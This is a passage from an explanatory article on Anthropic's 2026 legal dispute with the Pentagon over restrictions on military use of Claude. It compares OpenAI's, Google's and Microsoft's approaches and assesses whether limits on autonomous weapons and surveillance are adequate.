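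At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Urgency had also been a factor in April, when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during a war. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed military procurement against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

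On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December. For now, the Pentagon and contractors working for it cannot use Claude in the systems the designation covers, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies.

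### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to lift their guardrails for government users in unclassified settings, according to Built In. In February 2026, xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses in classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work hours after Hegseth's order against Anthropic.

OpenAI says its contract allows all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This adds little to existing rules, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve every attack. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearance. These arrangements could matter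 more than the contract's wording, because a company that runs the filters might notice a use that Anthropic could not have seen. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo and later apologised for its tone.

In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If so, Google has put its concerns in writing but left the Pentagon to interpret them. Some employees at both companies disagreed with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, their competitor, and filed a court brief supporting it.

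### Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

Google once set stricter limits than Anthropic. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against its work for Project Maven, and that June Google announced it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, though it said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. In February 2025 it removed both pledges, and its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

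Maven continued after Google withdrew because other companies did the work. The withdrawal did keep Google's own engineers off the project, as many of them had asked. But Google's principles lasted less than seven years, and because the company had adopted them voluntarily, it was free to drop them.

A supplier that hosts a customer's data on its own servers can cut off services to that customer. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said its terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its reviewers examined business records, such as billing and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files.

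Those records supported parts of the reporting, but Microsoft had looked for misuse earlier that year and found none. In May it had acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The journalists' reporting, which drew on sources including leaked documents, showed Microsoft where to look. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, well before Microsoft cut the services. The decision still made the surveillance harder to carry out, but Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

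Microsoft's rule protected people in Gaza, but Anthropic's surveillance limit covers only Americans, and Amodei explicitly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A model could therefore help search a foreign population's messages for targets without breaching either of Anthropic's two limits.

### Whether a ban on autonomous weapons is enough

Critics object that Anthropic's limit on weapons barely restricts decision support. The limit covers systems that take people "out of the loop entirely", and Amodei has said he is proud to support military uses that include operational planning. If Claude ranked targets and an officer approved the top five in two minutes, the limit would permit the strikes. An officer also approved the school in Minab as a target, so the limit would have permitted that strike even if Claude had proposed the target.

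The company can reply that a person might catch the model's mistakes. This is a real benefit, but reviewers can miss many errors, especially rare ones. Amodei's argument about reliability therefore applies to decision support too. A model that is too unreliable to choose targets alone remains unreliable when an officer has no time or evidence to check its choices. Villar's warning that approval can give a strike illusory legitimacy also applies.

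The ban on autonomous weapons would become more useful as the pace of war increased. A force that receives more targets than its officers can review will be tempted to let software approve the easy ones, and the ban would at least prevent that. The surveillance limit, by contrast, applies whether or not an official approves each search.

A supplier could try to extend its limits to decision support by requiring a minimum review time for each target. But it could not see whether officers complied, and the Pentagon would probably call the rule another veto. A disclosure requirement would be easier to defend. The supplier would have to report how often its model ranks or identifies test targets wrongly, and under what conditions. The military would have to measure how many of those errors its own officers catch. The Pentagon could write both requirements into its contracts without giving any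 company a say over a strike.
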